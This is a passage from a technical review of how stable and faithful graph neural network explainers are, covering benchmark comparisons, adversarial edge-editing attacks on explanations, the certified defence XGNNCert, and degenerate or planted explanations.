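On ogbn-arxiv, GraphMask was again the most stable method, at 0.125, but also the least faithful. Its unfaithfulness was 0.586, compared with 0.431 for random edges and 0.338 for PGExplainer. GraphMask's explanations can hardly be useful here, since random edges reproduced the GNN's behaviour better.

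Constant gates could produce both results. If GraphMask's gates kept nearly every edge on Credit defaulter, the explanation would hardly change between inputs, and the GNN would receive almost its full input and give almost its usual output. If the gates dropped nearly every edge on ogbn-arxiv, the explanation would also hardly change, but the GNN would have little input left. Selecting a fixed share of the edges wouldn't fix this if the gates gave them all the same score, because storage order would then determine which edges were selected. GraphMask may instead have learned a good rule on one dataset and a bad one on the other. The size of each mask before the cut-off would show which happened.

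### A smaller change to the same nodes

PGExplainer's chance-level result is puzzling because, with fixed weights, its scores depend only on the embeddings. A likely explanation is that the perturbation was large enough to change the embeddings completely. Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju describe their changes as infinitesimal, but they added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each feature with probability 0.1. On Cora, this changes about 143 features, and the noise vector has a typical length of 12, compared with 4.5 for the feature vector of a paper that contains 20 of the dictionary's words.

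On the graphs of people, another experiment makes this explanation unlikely. To test fairness, Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju flipped a single sensitive feature (age, race or gender), left everything else unchanged, and measured the same distance. These are the results for Recidivism:

| Method | Noise and rewiring | One feature flipped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random edges | 0.376 | 0.376 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.374 | 0.364 |
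| PGExplainer | 0.371 | 0.355 |
| Input gradients | 0.285 | 0.173 |
| GraphMask | 0.251 | 0.013 |

When the input changed less, the explanations from gradients and GraphMask changed much less, but those from GNNExplainer and PGExplainer changed almost as much as before. The other two graphs of people show the same pattern.

GNNExplainer's result makes sense because it restarts from random values however small the change to the input is. PGExplainer shouldn't behave this way if its weights stay fixed and it draws no random numbers after training. Perhaps the implementation kept sampling random edge weights while explaining, or refitted PGExplainer for each node. Or perhaps PGExplainer had learned so little that all its scores were nearly tied. In any of these cases, the experiment would be weak evidence about a properly trained PGExplainer with fixed weights.

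GNNExplainer was also about as faithful as random edges. Its unfaithfulness was 0.042 on Recidivism, against 0.040 for random edges, and 0.430 on ogbn-arxiv, against 0.431. Its masks may have been close to random in these tests.

The same paper includes a small test of graph classification on molecules. GNNExplainer scored 0.490 for instability, compared with 0.492 for random node features and 0.366 for random edges, with standard errors of around 0.05. GNNExplainer was therefore no more stable than the random baselines, but the test did not include PGExplainer or GraphMask.

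### Accuracy before and after noise

Yuan and colleagues also tested node classification, and they found PGExplainer much more stable than GNNExplainer. Their stability score is the change in accuracy after they attach noise nodes to a graph with a planted pattern:

| Method | BA-Shapes: accuracy | BA-Shapes: change | BA-Community: accuracy | BA-Community: change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
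| GNNExplainer | 0.879 | 0.172 | 0.919 | 0.182 |
| PGExplainer | 0.715 | 0.052 | 0.684 | 0.118 |
| DeepLift | 0.570 | 0.043 | 0.419 | 0.084 |

DeepLift had low accuracy on BA-Shapes, and on BA-Community it had both the best stability score and the worst accuracy. Its accuracy there was below 0.5, which means it tended to rank the planted edges below the others.

PGExplainer's advantage over GNNExplainer is open to a similar objection. If the changes in accuracy are all losses, as one would expect, GNNExplainer is still the more accurate method after the noise, despite being "less stable". Its accuracy would fall to about 0.71 on BA-Shapes and 0.74 on BA-Community, while PGExplainer's would fall to about 0.66 and 0.57.

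Random scores would get an accuracy of 0.5, so it's fairer to compare how much of its lead over 0.5 each method lost. On BA-Shapes, GNNExplainer lost 45% and PGExplainer 24%. On BA-Community, GNNExplainer lost 43% and PGExplainer 64%. Because the method that lost less differs between the two datasets, these results are weak evidence for or against the claim that trained explainers vary less.

### Random graphs and equally good features

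A new seed can also change the GNN. *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task* (Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov, 2026) studied this with GNNs that distinguish two kinds of artificial graph. In Erdős–Rényi graphs, edges join nodes at random. In Barabási–Albert graphs, new nodes are more likely to attach to well-connected ones, so a few nodes end up with very many neighbours. Each node had four features: its degree (number of neighbours), its neighbours' average degree, its clustering coefficient (how densely its neighbours are connected to each other) and its core number (how deep it sits in the densely connected part of the graph).

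All the models classified every graph correctly, but GNNExplainer's feature scores changed with the GNN's architecture, number of layers, embedding size and seed. Degree, which Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov expected to matter most, often scored no higher than neighbour degree or core number. Only the clustering coefficient consistently scored low, as they expected, since neither kind of graph has much clustering.

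They found similar changes with randomised versions of four real networks, including the US airport network and a network of human proteins. Each version preserved a different amount of the original's structure, and the GNNs learned to tell the versions apart. They concluded that people should use GNNExplainer's feature scores with caution.

That advice is reasonable, but the variation may come from the GNNs being explained rather than from GNNExplainer. Core number alone should be enough to separate the artificial graphs. A node's core number is the largest k for which it belongs to a group of nodes that each have at least k neighbours within the group. When every new node in a Barabási–Albert graph attaches with three edges, practically every node has core number 3. An Erdős–Rényi graph of the same size has some nodes with only one or two neighbours, so those nodes have lower core numbers.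 Degree also separates the graphs, as does any mixture of the two. Nothing in training favours one of these solutions, so the seed may determine which one a GNN learns.

The published comparison also averages over many graphs, so variation from GNNExplainer's random starts should mostly cancel out. The remaining shifts probably come from differences between the GNNs, and a faithful trained explainer's output would change with those differences too. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov didn't test a trained explainer, and they couldn't have included PGExplainer because it doesn't score node features.

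### Which differences could explain the conflict

The choice of similarity measure can't account for much of the difference between these results. If two explanations each contain 25% of the edges, an L1 distance converts directly into a Jaccard similarity. PGExplainer's distance of 0.364 on Credit defaulter becomes a similarity of 0.16, and the chance distance of 0.375 becomes 0.14. In the tests by Kosan and colleagues, PGExplainer's lowest average similarity between seeds was 0.42, on graphs where the average size implies a chance level of 0.07.

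The size of the explanation matters more for comparisons between datasets, since ten edges are about 60% of an average AIDS molecule but 10% of an average IMDB-B network. Covering so much of each molecule could shrink the gap between two explainers on AIDS, but explanation size wouldn't make PGExplainer score at chance level on Credit defaulter.

The task is more likely to have contributed, but it doesn't explain why flipping one feature was nearly as disruptive as noise and rewiring together. In node classification, PGExplainer uses the target node's embedding to score every edge. Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju perturbed that node, so one change could shift all the scores at once. However, such a shift needn't reorder the edges, and Yuan and colleagues got small changes for PGExplainer in node classification too, even though their noise nodes were also near the target.

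The most likely remaining cause is a difference in how the teams ran the explainers. In the experiments by Kosan and colleagues, PGExplainer apparently ran with fixed weights, while GNNExplainer's score included the variation between random starts. In those by Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju, both methods behaved as if they had started afresh each time. If so, the benchmarks don't really contradict each other, because only the second set of experiments had both methods restarting.

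### An experiment to separate the causes

The comparison between GNNExplainer and PGExplainer changes two things at once. PGExplainer shares its weights across graphs, and it also stops using random numbers after training. An experiment could vary these separately by explaining one frozen GNN with four versions of the same method:

1. a separate mask for each graph, from a random start
2. a separate mask for each graph, with every edge starting from the same value
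3. a PGExplainer network fitted to one graph at a time, from the same initial weights
4. a PGExplainer network trained once on many graphs

If the second version is about as stable as the fourth, most of the advantage comes from removing the random start, and users of GNNExplainer could get it by doing the same. They would still see only one of several possible explanations when two groups are equally good. If only the fourth is stable, the advantage comes from sharing the weights. The third version scores edges from embeddings, like the fourth, so it tests whether the network itself makes a difference.

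All four should explain the same altered inputs: one added edge, several added edges, and noise in the features, with each change tested separately. The researchers should discard cases where the predicted class changes and report how many there were. They should also run each test on both node and graph classification, because none of these stability comparisons tested the same trained explainer on both tasks.

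Researchers also need to run the versions with a random start several times on both the original and the altered graph to separate the effect of the change from the variation between runs.

As a baseline, random selections of the same size should go through the same code, including its handling of ties and small graphs. Another useful baseline would take the first k edges in storage order, which would reveal any agreement that comes from the software. With both baselines, the choice between Jaccard similarity and L1 distance matters little, and researchers can compute both from the same masks.

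The fourth version needs many training seeds, perhaps twenty, with a separate result for each. An average over seeds could hide that a trained explainer is excellent in fifteen runs and useless in five, and someone who trains PGExplainer only once could get one of the useless runs.

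## Changes chosen to alter the explanation, and guarantees against them

Testing random edits shows how much an explanation typically changes, but it can miss the edits that change the explanation most. A molecule with 30 atoms has 435 pairs of atoms, so there are about 94,000 ways to add or remove two bonds. If ten of those edits overturn the explanation, a test of a hundred random edits will almost certainly find none of them, while a deliberate search may find them in a few seconds.

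### The attacker's problem

Li, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile*, state the problem formally. An explainer marks the edges $E_S$ in a graph $G$ with edge set $E$. The attacker looks for an altered edge set $\tilde E$, on which the explainer marks $\tilde E_S$ instead:

$$\max_{\tilde E}\; |E_S \setminus \tilde E_S| \quad \text{subject to} \quad E_S \subseteq \tilde E, \;\; |E \,\triangle\, \tilde E| \le \xi, \;\; \Lambda(G, \tilde G) < \tau, \;\; f(\tilde G) = y$$

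The attacker tries to remove as many of the marked edges as possible from the explanation. All of them have to stay in the graph, because deleting them would change the explanation trivially. The attacker can add and delete at most $\xi$ edges in total. The statistic $\Lambda$ compares how many neighbours the nodes have before and after these changes, so that the altered graph doesn't stand out. The GNN $f$ must still predict the correct class $y$.

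In their proof for STORE, Chen and colleagues assume that an explanation stays the same in every larger graph that contains it. The attacker keeps every marked edge in the graph, so an attack that only adds edges could never succeed against an explainer with this property.

Finding the best edit is NP-hard, which means no known method solves it quickly in general. Published attacks only approximate it, so the worst case may be worse than their results.

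### Changing two edges

Li, Pang and colleagues attacked GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and GSAT, each explaining a graph convolutional network. Their attacker knows the explainer's loss function and which edges it marked, but not its weights or scores. The stronger of their two attacks simulates how the explainer would fit its mask and searches for edits that lower the scores of the marked edges. It then tries different splits of the edit budget between additions and deletions, runs the explainer on each edited graph and keeps the graph whose explanation changed most.

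They used three artificial datasets with planted patterns (House, Community and Cycle), a network of Amazon products that people buy together, the 4,337 mutagenicity molecules and a set of Reddit discussion threads. The budget was 10 edges for the Amazon network and 2 for each molecule or thread. *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* reports the percentage of marked edges that dropped out, first for random edits and then for the stronger attack:

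| Dataset | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer | GSAT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| House | 5.0 → 20.0 | 16.6 → 41.5 | 34.0 → 51.3 |
| Community | 16.8 → 29.8 | 10.5 → 24.6 | 13.7 → 45.5 |
| Cycle | 23.0 → 64.4 | 5.3 → 47.9 | 9.3 → 48.5 |
| Amazon products | 21.1 → 42.2 | 7.7 → 36.1 | 11.9 → 31.9 |
| Molecules | 34.6 → 64.8 | 44.7 → 64.8 | 26.1 → 69.9 |
| Reddit | 33.3 → 48.1 | 29.7 → 43.1 | 26.8 → 57.4 |

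Two edits chosen to alter a molecule's explanation replaced about two thirds of it (a Jaccard similarity of about 0.2). Training one explainer for many graphs, as PGExplainer does, helped a little. Its explanations changed less than GNNExplainer's on four datasets, by the same amount on one, and more on House. On molecules, explanations changed most for GSAT, which usually builds the explanation into the model.

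The comparison with random edits makes the attack look somewhat stronger than it is, because the attacker keeps the best of several candidates while the random baseline seems to get a single draw. The sample is also small, at 40 molecules and 40 Reddit threads. The altered explanations still overlapped with the originals far more than random selections would. On Reddit the explainers marked 10 edges out of about 152, so two unrelated selections would differ in about 93% of their edges.

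GNNExplainer's random restarts probably didn't inflate its results. On House, random edits replaced only 5% of the edges it marked, and the researchers list its fitting as deterministic, so they presumably fixed its starting values. Restarts could have inflated the results, since in a later paper the same team reran GNNExplainer on unchanged graphs from five other datasets, and 37% to 77% of the marked edges differed between runs.

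An attacker who doesn't know the explainer's loss function can substitute a generic one. Li, Pang and colleagues write that this still beats their simple baselines, but there are exceptions. Against PGExplainer on molecules, the generic version replaced 49% of the marked edges, while simply deleting the highest-scoring unmarked edges replaced 56%. (That baseline does need access to the scores.)

They also checked whether a defender could detect the altered graphs by comparing them with the originals. The comparison helped little, because every pair scored above 0.95 on two standard measures of graph similarity.

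### An attack with full knowledge of the model

Li, Geisler and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire*, give the attacker complete knowledge of the GNN and the explainer. Their method, GXAttack, targets PGExplainer, partly because an earlier benchmark had found its explanations the least unstable. If $P$ is the GNN's output on the original graph, $\hat P$ its output on the altered one, and $M$ and $\hat M$ are the two masks, GXAttack maximises

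$$\sum_c P(c)\log \hat P(c) + \beta\left(1 - \frac{M \cdot \hat M}{\lVert M\rVert\,\lVert \hat M\rVert}\right)$$

within the edge budget. The first term keeps the prediction the same, and the second pushes the masks apart.

The attack was tested on node classification in seven artificial graphs with between 59 and 1,018 nodes. It could change at most 10 edges in the smallest graph and 15 in the others, and it changed between 3.3 and 7.0 on average. The predicted class almost never changed. On the Syn2 dataset, the Jaccard similarity between PGExplainer's explanations and the planted pattern fell from 0.641 to 0.375. Longer optimisation made the attack stronger. Nodes were harder to attack if the GNN classified them with over 90% confidence or if they had many neighbours.

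The random baselines don't fit this attack well. Flipping 15 random edges hardly affected accuracy, but most of those edges were probably too far from the target node to matter. Rewiring 16 edges near the target reduced accuracy on Syn2 to 0.045, but it also changed the predicted class of 20% of the nodes. A better baseline would change about six random edges near the target and discard cases where the prediction changed.

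It is also doubtful that the second term of the objective causes the result. The attack worked about equally well for every $\beta$ between 0.000001 and 10, although the explanation should have almost no weight at the lower end. The masks before and after the attack had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.99. On six of the seven datasets, random flipping gave a lower similarity, so it changed the explanation more by the measure that GXAttack is designed to change, though it also used more edges.

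### Why the same edits disturb different explainers

Li, Geisler and colleagues applied the edits they had chosen against PGExplainer to other methods. These are the accuracies on Syn2 from a single run:

| Method | Before | After | Relative loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGExplainer | 0.648 | 0.347 | 46% |
| GradCAM (gradients) | 0.708 | 0.397 | 44% |
| GNNExplainer | 0.711 | 0.397 | 44% |
| GNN-LRP (decomposition) | 0.713 | 0.394 | 45% |
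| SubgraphX (search over subgraphs) | 0.532 | 0.375 | 30% |
| Random edges | 0.170 | 0.096 | 44% |

The explainer in the last row, which marks random edges, lost as large a share of its accuracy as GNNExplainer did, even though an attacker can't control which edges it marks. On the other five datasets with published figures, the random explainer lost 21–35% of its accuracy and PGExplainer lost 30–37%.

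The changes to the graph must have made the planted pattern harder to match. GXAttack has no rule against deleting edges of the pattern. Adding an edge to a distant node also brings that node's other edges into the target's neighbourhood. Because the explanation consists of the top 25% of edges, it then has to include more edges, and some of the extra ones will be wrong. Part of the measured damage is therefore not caused by the explainers.

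The transfer results of Li, Pang and colleagues are better evidence because the experiments compare explanations with each other and do not allow marked edges to be deleted. On molecules, 54% of the edges marked by a gradient method were replaced in the explanation after their edits, compared with 18% after random edits. The figures were 40% and 11% for Gem, and 35% and 15% for GraphSVX, a surrogate method.

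These methods compute their scores differently but explain the same GNN on the same data, which suggests that part of the fragility lies in the GNN or the data. If a molecule has two groups that are each enough for the prediction, a small edit could change how every explainer divides its scores between them. The GNN's behaviour can also change while the predicted class stays the same. GXAttack moved the predicted probability of the original class by 0.09 to 0.16 on average, compared with at most 0.05 for random flips.

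Researchers could test whether the GNN came to rely on different edges by deleting the old explanation's edges from the altered graph and, separately, the new explanation's edges. If deleting the old explanation's edges lowers the predicted probability more, the new explanation is wrong, but if deleting the new explanation's edges lowers it more, the explainer correctly reflected a change in which edges the GNN relies on. Neither attack paper reports such a test.

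### XGNNCert step by step

A defence that withstands known attacks may still fail against new ones. Li, Pang and colleagues (2025) therefore built XGNNCert, described in *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks Against Graph Perturbation Attacks*, which has a proven guarantee. For each graph, it computes a number $M$ such that after any edit of up to $M$ edges, the prediction stays the same and at least $\lambda$ of the $k$ marked edges remain in the explanation.

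1. **Divide.** A hash function, which maps any text to a fixed number, assigns every pair of nodes to one of $T$ groups. The edges of the graph in group $i$ form subgraph $i$.
2. **Fill up.** These subgraphs are too sparse to explain, so XGNNCert adds edges to them. For subgraph $i$, it picks a fraction $p$ of the other groups at random and joins every pair of nodes in those groups, whether or not the original graph has that edge. The result is a hybrid graph.
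3. **Classify and vote.** A GNN classifies each hybrid graph, and the class with the most votes wins.
4. **Explain and vote.** An explainer such as PGExplainer scores the edges of each hybrid graph that voted for the winning class. An edge gets a vote whenever it is among the top-scoring edges, for example the top 30%. The $k$ edges of the original graph with the most votes form the explanation.

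The guarantee depends on each original edge affecting only one hybrid graph. This is true because each edge belongs to one group, and the edges added to form the hybrid graphs are the same whatever the original graph looks like. Changing $M$ edges therefore changes at most $M$ hybrid graphs, and each changed hybrid graph can remove at most one vote from an edge or class and add at most one to a rival.

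Suppose there are 11 hybrid graphs, of which 9 vote "mutagenic" and 2 "non-mutagenic". Three changed edges could turn this into 6 to 5, which still leaves the prediction intact, but a fourth could reverse it. The votes for the edges are as follows:

| Edge | Votes | In the explanation ($k = 3$) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nitrogen–oxygen bond 1 | 9 | yes |
| Nitrogen–oxygen bond 2 | 8 | yes |
| Carbon–nitrogen bond | 5 | yes |
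| Ring bond 1 | 4 | no |
| Ring bond 2 | 3 | no |
| Best bond that an attacker could add | 2 | no |

(All other bonds have one vote or none.) To guarantee that at least two of the three marked bonds survive, XGNNCert compares the second-best marked bond with the second-best rival. In general, for the marked edge $l$ with the $\lambda$-th most votes and the rival $h$ with the $(k-\lambda+1)$-th most, the condition is

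$$n_l - n_h > 2M$$

apart from a rule for ties. Here 8 − 3 = 5, so the guarantee covers two changed edges. With three, the second nitrogen–oxygen bond could fall to 5 votes while the ring bonds rise to 7 and 6, and both would overtake it.

For one surviving bond, the difference is 9 − 2 = 7, so the certificate covers three changes, as many as the prediction can withstand. For all three bonds, the difference is 5 − 4 = 1, so the certificate doesn't cover even one change. A near-tie at the cut-off is as much a problem here as for the explainers without voting.

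### Certified sizes and what they cost

On a dataset with planted house patterns, XGNNCert guarantees that at least two edges of the pattern stay in the explanation after arbitrary changes, up to an average of 6.2 changes per test graph. The paper gives the pattern's size as five edges in one place and six in another. Against XGNNCert, the researchers' own two-edge attack replaced at most 7.4% of the marked edges on the five datasets, compared with 48–84% against V-InfoR, an earlier defence without a guarantee.

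The next table shows the drop in performance on unattacked graphs for $T = 70$. Explanation accuracy is the share of marked edges that belong to the known pattern.

| Dataset | PGExplainer | With XGNNCert | GNN's prediction accuracy | With XGNNCert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| House | 0.740 | 0.725 | 0.920 | 0.905 |
| Diamond | 0.745 | 0.729 | 0.965 | 0.935 |
| Wheel | 0.629 | 0.571 | 0.915 | 0.900 |
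| Benzene | 0.552 | 0.468 | 0.758 | 0.723 |
| Fluoride carbonyl | 0.531 | 0.373 | 0.711 | 0.692 |

The losses are small on the first two datasets and substantial on the molecules in the last two. The result for Wheel may be no better than chance. The average graph in that dataset has 14 edges and the pattern has 8, so on average 57% of 8 randomly chosen edges would be correct. Graphs that contain the pattern are probably larger than average, which would lower the chance level. XGNNCert also needs about $T$ times as much computation as its base explainer, although it can process the hybrid graphs in parallel.

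A less obvious drawback is that, for a typical graph in the House dataset, most of the votes don't depend on the graph's own edges. The average graph has about 16 edges, so with 70 groups, at most 16 hybrid graphs can contain an edge from the original graph's own subgraph. The other 54 or more would be identical for any graph with the same nodes, so their votes depend only on the node features and the added edges. This probably explains much of XGNNCert's robustness, because an attacker who changes edges can't affect the votes from hybrid graphs that never receive those edges.

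The guarantee can keep a prediction the same when it should change. If a graph is certified for six changes, an attacker could delete all six edges of a house motif without changing the predicted class, even if the correct class depends on the house.

### What the certificate leaves out

The guarantee for the explanation assumes that the attacker doesn't delete marked edges. Without this assumption, six deletions could remove an entire six-edge explanation, so a guarantee that two of its edges survive would be false.

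The certificate covers only changes to edges, and the current version works only for graph classification. It doesn't cover altered node features, added nodes, or renumbered nodes. Renumbering matters because the hash function uses the node numbers. If a chemist numbers the atoms of a molecule in another order, the bonds fall into different groups, and the explanation may change although the molecule hasn't. Over five random orderings, the average accuracy of the explanations varied little on Benzene and somewhat more on fluoride carbonyl, but an average doesn't show whether individual explanations stayed the same.

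XGNNCert is also not purely post-hoc. A GNN trained only on ordinary graphs misclassified 35–65% of the hybrid graphs when $T$ was 30, so XGNNCert trains the GNN on hybrid graphs as well. The certified explanation therefore describes the retrained GNN's vote, not the original GNN's behaviour.

### Work from 2026

Some recent papers use attack methods to produce explanations. *ATEX-CF* (Zhang, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses the edges an attacker would add to a graph as candidates for counterfactual explanations. The prediction is supposed to change here, so this isn't an attack on explanations in the sense above.

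*A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) measures the Jaccard similarity of counterfactual edits before and after noise. If an explainer offers several alternatives, the score uses the most similar pair, which is close to the opposite of a worst-case test and favours explainers that offer more alternatives. *Beyond Edge Deletion* (2026), which introduces the counterfactual explainer XPlore, leaves resistance to manipulation for future work.

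### When nobody is attacking

A successful attack shows that a small edit to a graph can damage its explanation, but not how common such edits are. Their frequency matters more to a chemist who faces no adversary. Researchers could estimate it by sampling edits that preserve the prediction and reporting how often more than half of the explanation changes. They should count only edits that produce possible molecules, which the attacks don't require. Random edits are already a concern, since two of them replaced 45% of the bonds PGExplainer marked.

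But ordinary use can come close to the worst case. A chemist who looks through several hundred variants of a molecule and follows up the one with the most promising explanation is also searching for unusual explanations. An explanation chosen this way is more likely than a typical one to be an artefact.

In social networks, the people whom a GNN classifies choose some of the edges themselves. Li, Pang and colleagues give the example of a malicious user who connects with ordinary users. If the GNN still flags the account, the explainer may mark those connections, and a moderator could wrongly suspect the ordinary users. (Maliciously planted explanations also raise the question of when an explanation should change.)

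Guarantees could be useful even when there is no attacker, because they also cover accidental errors, such as a friendship missing from social network data. Most datasets probably contain such errors, and a guarantee against one or two of them would be worth having even if it didn't cover six.

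## Whether an explanation ought to stay constant

Suppose a chemist adds a carbon to the far end of a molecule. The GNN still predicts "mutagenic", and still does so because of the NO2 group. If the explainer now marks a ring instead, the chemist may wrongly conclude that the extra carbon changed how the GNN classifies the molecule. The main argument for stability is that a new explanation misleads the reader when neither the prediction nor the reasons for it have changed. Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju count both stability and faithfulness among the properties of a reliable explanation.

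Cross-graph consistency is similarly useful because it makes explanations easier to test. If an explainer marks the same group in hundreds of mutagenic molecules, a chemist can remove the group and run the GNN again, and an auditor can count how often the group occurs in each class. An explainer that marks unrelated bonds in every molecule is much harder to test.

Both arguments assume that the GNN's reasons stay the same. The usual stability tests check at most that the prediction does.

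### A mask that never changes

An explainer could ignore the GNN and always mark the first ten edges in the file. Its explanations would be useless, but their Jaccard similarity would be 1 for every perturbation, seed and architecture, as long as the altered graph kept those edges in place.

Training can produce something close to such an explainer, though nobody proposes one. On one citation network, GraphMask was the most stable method, but its explanations were less faithful than randomly chosen edges. Penalizing changes in the explanation during training carries the same risk. After fine-tuning for self-consistency without a penalty on explanation size, GAT marked almost every bond.

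Requiring sufficiency as well would rule out most arbitrary masks, but the entire graph would still qualify as an explanation, so a fair comparison also has to limit the explanation's size.

### When fairness requires a change

Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju also propose a criterion under which some explanations have to change. They take a person $u$ in a graph, flip a sensitive feature such as gender to get $u^s$, and require that

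$$\mathcal{D}(E_u, E_{u^s}) \propto f(\mathcal{G}_u) - f(\mathcal{G}_{u^s})$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distance between the two explanations and $f$ is the GNN's output. They call this property counterfactual fairness preservation. If flipping gender raises the predicted probability of default from 0.2 to 0.8, the explanation should change a lot, because gender evidently mattered to the prediction. The explanation should stay the same if the prediction does.

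However, their experiments report only the distance on the left and treat lower values as better. An explainer that gave the same explanation at 0.2 and at 0.8 would get a perfect score while hiding the GNN's bias. The theorems also put only upper limits on the distance, so they can't guarantee that an explanation changes enough when the GNN is biased.

Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju found a correlation of 0.85 between this fairness score and instability. That isn't surprising, since both scores measure how far an explanation moves after a change to the same node. Plotting that distance against the change in prediction for many people would be more informative, because it would show whether the two rise together.

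Even measured that way, the criterion would be too strict in one respect. Suppose a GNN approves a man's loan because of his income. After someone flips the gender feature, it approves the loan with the same probability, but because of his repayment history. A faithful explanation would reveal that the GNN treats the two applicants differently, but the criterion would count the changed explanation as a violation because the prediction didn't change.

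### The same prediction by another route

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* that an explanation should vary when the model's behaviour differs, even if the prediction doesn't. They trained a small neural network to classify points arranged in circles and then moved some points slightly. The predicted classes stayed the same, but some of the moved points had embeddings far from those of the original points and close to those of the other class.

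If an added bond made a GNN rely more on a molecule's NH2 group than on its NO2 group, the explanation ought to change. Variation between runs of GNNExplainer can also be informative when it shows that either of two groups is enough for the prediction.

### One edge, two rules

An explanation can also stay constant and reproduce every prediction without showing which rule the model follows. In *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) prove this with two simple classifiers. One predicts "positive" if the graph has at least one edge, and the other if every node has at least one edge.

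They define a trivial explanation as the smallest subgraph for which the classifier makes the same prediction as for the whole graph. For graphs with three nodes, the trivial explanations include:

| Graph | Rule A | Rule B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Triangle | positive: any one edge | positive: any one edge |
| Two joined nodes and a separate one | positive: the edge | negative: any one node |
| Three separate nodes | negative: any one node | negative: any one node |

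Whenever the rules agree on a graph, they also have the same trivial explanations for it. Explanations from a thousand such graphs wouldn't help tell the rules apart, even though the rules differ on the graph in the middle row. Under either rule, an explainer that marked a single edge in every positive graph would give explanations that are sufficient and perfectly consistent across graphs.

Another problem with the middle row is that a joined node, taken on its own, has no edges, so it reproduces the "negative" prediction as well as the separate node does. Under Rule B, a user would expect the separate node to be the explanation.

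This matters in practice because the training objectives of several self-interpretable GNNs favour trivial explanations. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions (perfect accuracy and scores of exactly 0 or 1), these models' training loss is lowest exactly when the explanations are trivial. They expect much the same of post-hoc explainers that search for a small sufficient subgraph, such as GNNExplainer and PGExplainer.

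Prime implicant explanations are stricter and do distinguish the rules. Each is a subgraph that keeps the prediction the same whichever of the remaining nodes and edges are added back, and no smaller part of it has this property. One edge of the triangle is enough for Rule A. Rule B needs two edges, which together touch all three nodes, because with only one edge, adding back the third node without its edges makes the prediction negative.

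For rules of the form "the graph contains this pattern", trivial explanations of positive predictions are also prime implicants. This is a good theoretical reason to expect constant explanations in chemistry. If a GNN predicts "mutagenic" exactly when it finds an NO2 group, the smallest explanation of every such prediction is an NO2 group. But the result doesn't cover negative predictions. A single carbon atom has no NO2 group, so it is enough to reproduce a "non-mutagenic" prediction for any molecule that contains carbon.

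Requiring an explanation to be necessary as well as sufficient makes it larger. Under Rule A, removing one marked edge from the triangle leaves two others, so the prediction does not change and the marked edge gets a necessity score of 0. The score is above 0 only if the explanation includes all three edges. Similarly, if either of two NO2 groups is sufficient, the explanation has to include at least part of both.

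### Green and violet nodes

Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*, describe a worse failure, in which the explanation has nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Their artificial dataset, RBGV, consists of graphs with red and blue nodes, and the task is to predict whether there are more blue nodes than red. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node, neither of which has any edges. A self-interpretable GNN can solve the task like this:

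1. The part that selects the explanation compares the numbers of red and blue nodes. It marks the violet node if there are more blue ones and the green node otherwise.
2. The classifier receives only the marked node. It outputs "more blue" for violet and "not more blue" for green.

The predictions are always correct, but the explanations are degenerate. The green and violet nodes occur in every graph, so they contain no information about the answer. The selecting part of the model does all the work and uses the two nodes as a code to pass on the result. (It can give an isolated node a score that depends on the other nodes because the GNN in these experiments adds a sum over the whole graph in every layer.)

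The usual losses don't discourage this. With GSAT's settings for this dataset (a default score of 0.3 and a penalty weight of 0.1), a node with a score of 1 costs

$$0.1 \times \log\frac{1}{0.3} \approx 0.12$$

and a node left at the default costs nothing. Marking the green node therefore costs 0.12 in total, while marking 100 red and blue nodes costs 12. Both solutions can classify every graph correctly, so the loss favours the green node. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues prove that solutions of this kind are optimal for GSAT, SMGNN, CAL and two other methods, provided that scores take only their extreme values and the explanation isn't empty.

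These degenerate explanations are perfectly stable. An edit can change which node the model marks only if it also changes the prediction, so the Jaccard similarity is 1 whenever the prediction stays the same. The explanations are also perfectly consistent across graphs, because the model marks the violet node in every graph with more blue nodes.

Degenerate explanations can also be unstable. In another example, every graph contains some motifs that are irrelevant to the answer, and the model encodes a positive prediction by marking either a star or a triangle, whichever is smaller. Joining two tips of the star creates a triangle, which changes the explanation but not the prediction. Whether an explanation is stable therefore doesn't reliably show whether it is faithful.

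Some other checks would expose the green and violet nodes. Swapping the two colours gives an equally good model, so retraining with new seeds might reverse them. Self-consistency fails for half the predictions because the model, given the violet node alone, finds no blue majority and marks green. The simplest check is the auditor's count. The violet node occurs in every graph of both classes, so it can't separate them. The auditor could easily reject this explanation because it was the same every time, which supports the case for cross-graph consistency, though only as a way of making explanations easier to test.

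### Planted explanations, and ones that arise in training

Azzolin, Teso and colleagues tested whether real models can learn this trick by choosing a meaningless explanation for each class and training models to mark it while still predicting correctly. They used RBGV, the 4,337 mutagenicity molecules, short texts labelled by sentiment, and images of handwritten digits converted into graphs. The models had to mark hydrogen atoms in mutagenic molecules and carbon atoms in the others. In the texts, they had to mark a comma or a full stop.

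The actual explanations closely matched the planted ones in nearly every case. The F1 score between them was at least 92% for GSAT, SMGNN and DIR (a method that keeps a fixed share of the nodes), except for SMGNN on the texts, where it was 59%. Accuracy hardly dropped. GSAT classified 79.6% of the molecules correctly, compared with 80.6% after normal training, and DIR's accuracy on the digits rose from 42% to 95%.

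In a variant of the experiment, the planted explanation was believable. The researchers coloured two corners of each digit image to match its class, as a stand-in for a protected attribute such as race, and trained models to mark only the digit. When the researchers swapped in the colours of other classes, accuracy fell from almost 100% to 0.1% for SMGNN and 3.4% for GSAT. The models relied heavily on the colours, but their explanations showed only the digit. Counting patterns wouldn't have caught this, because the digit also differs between classes.

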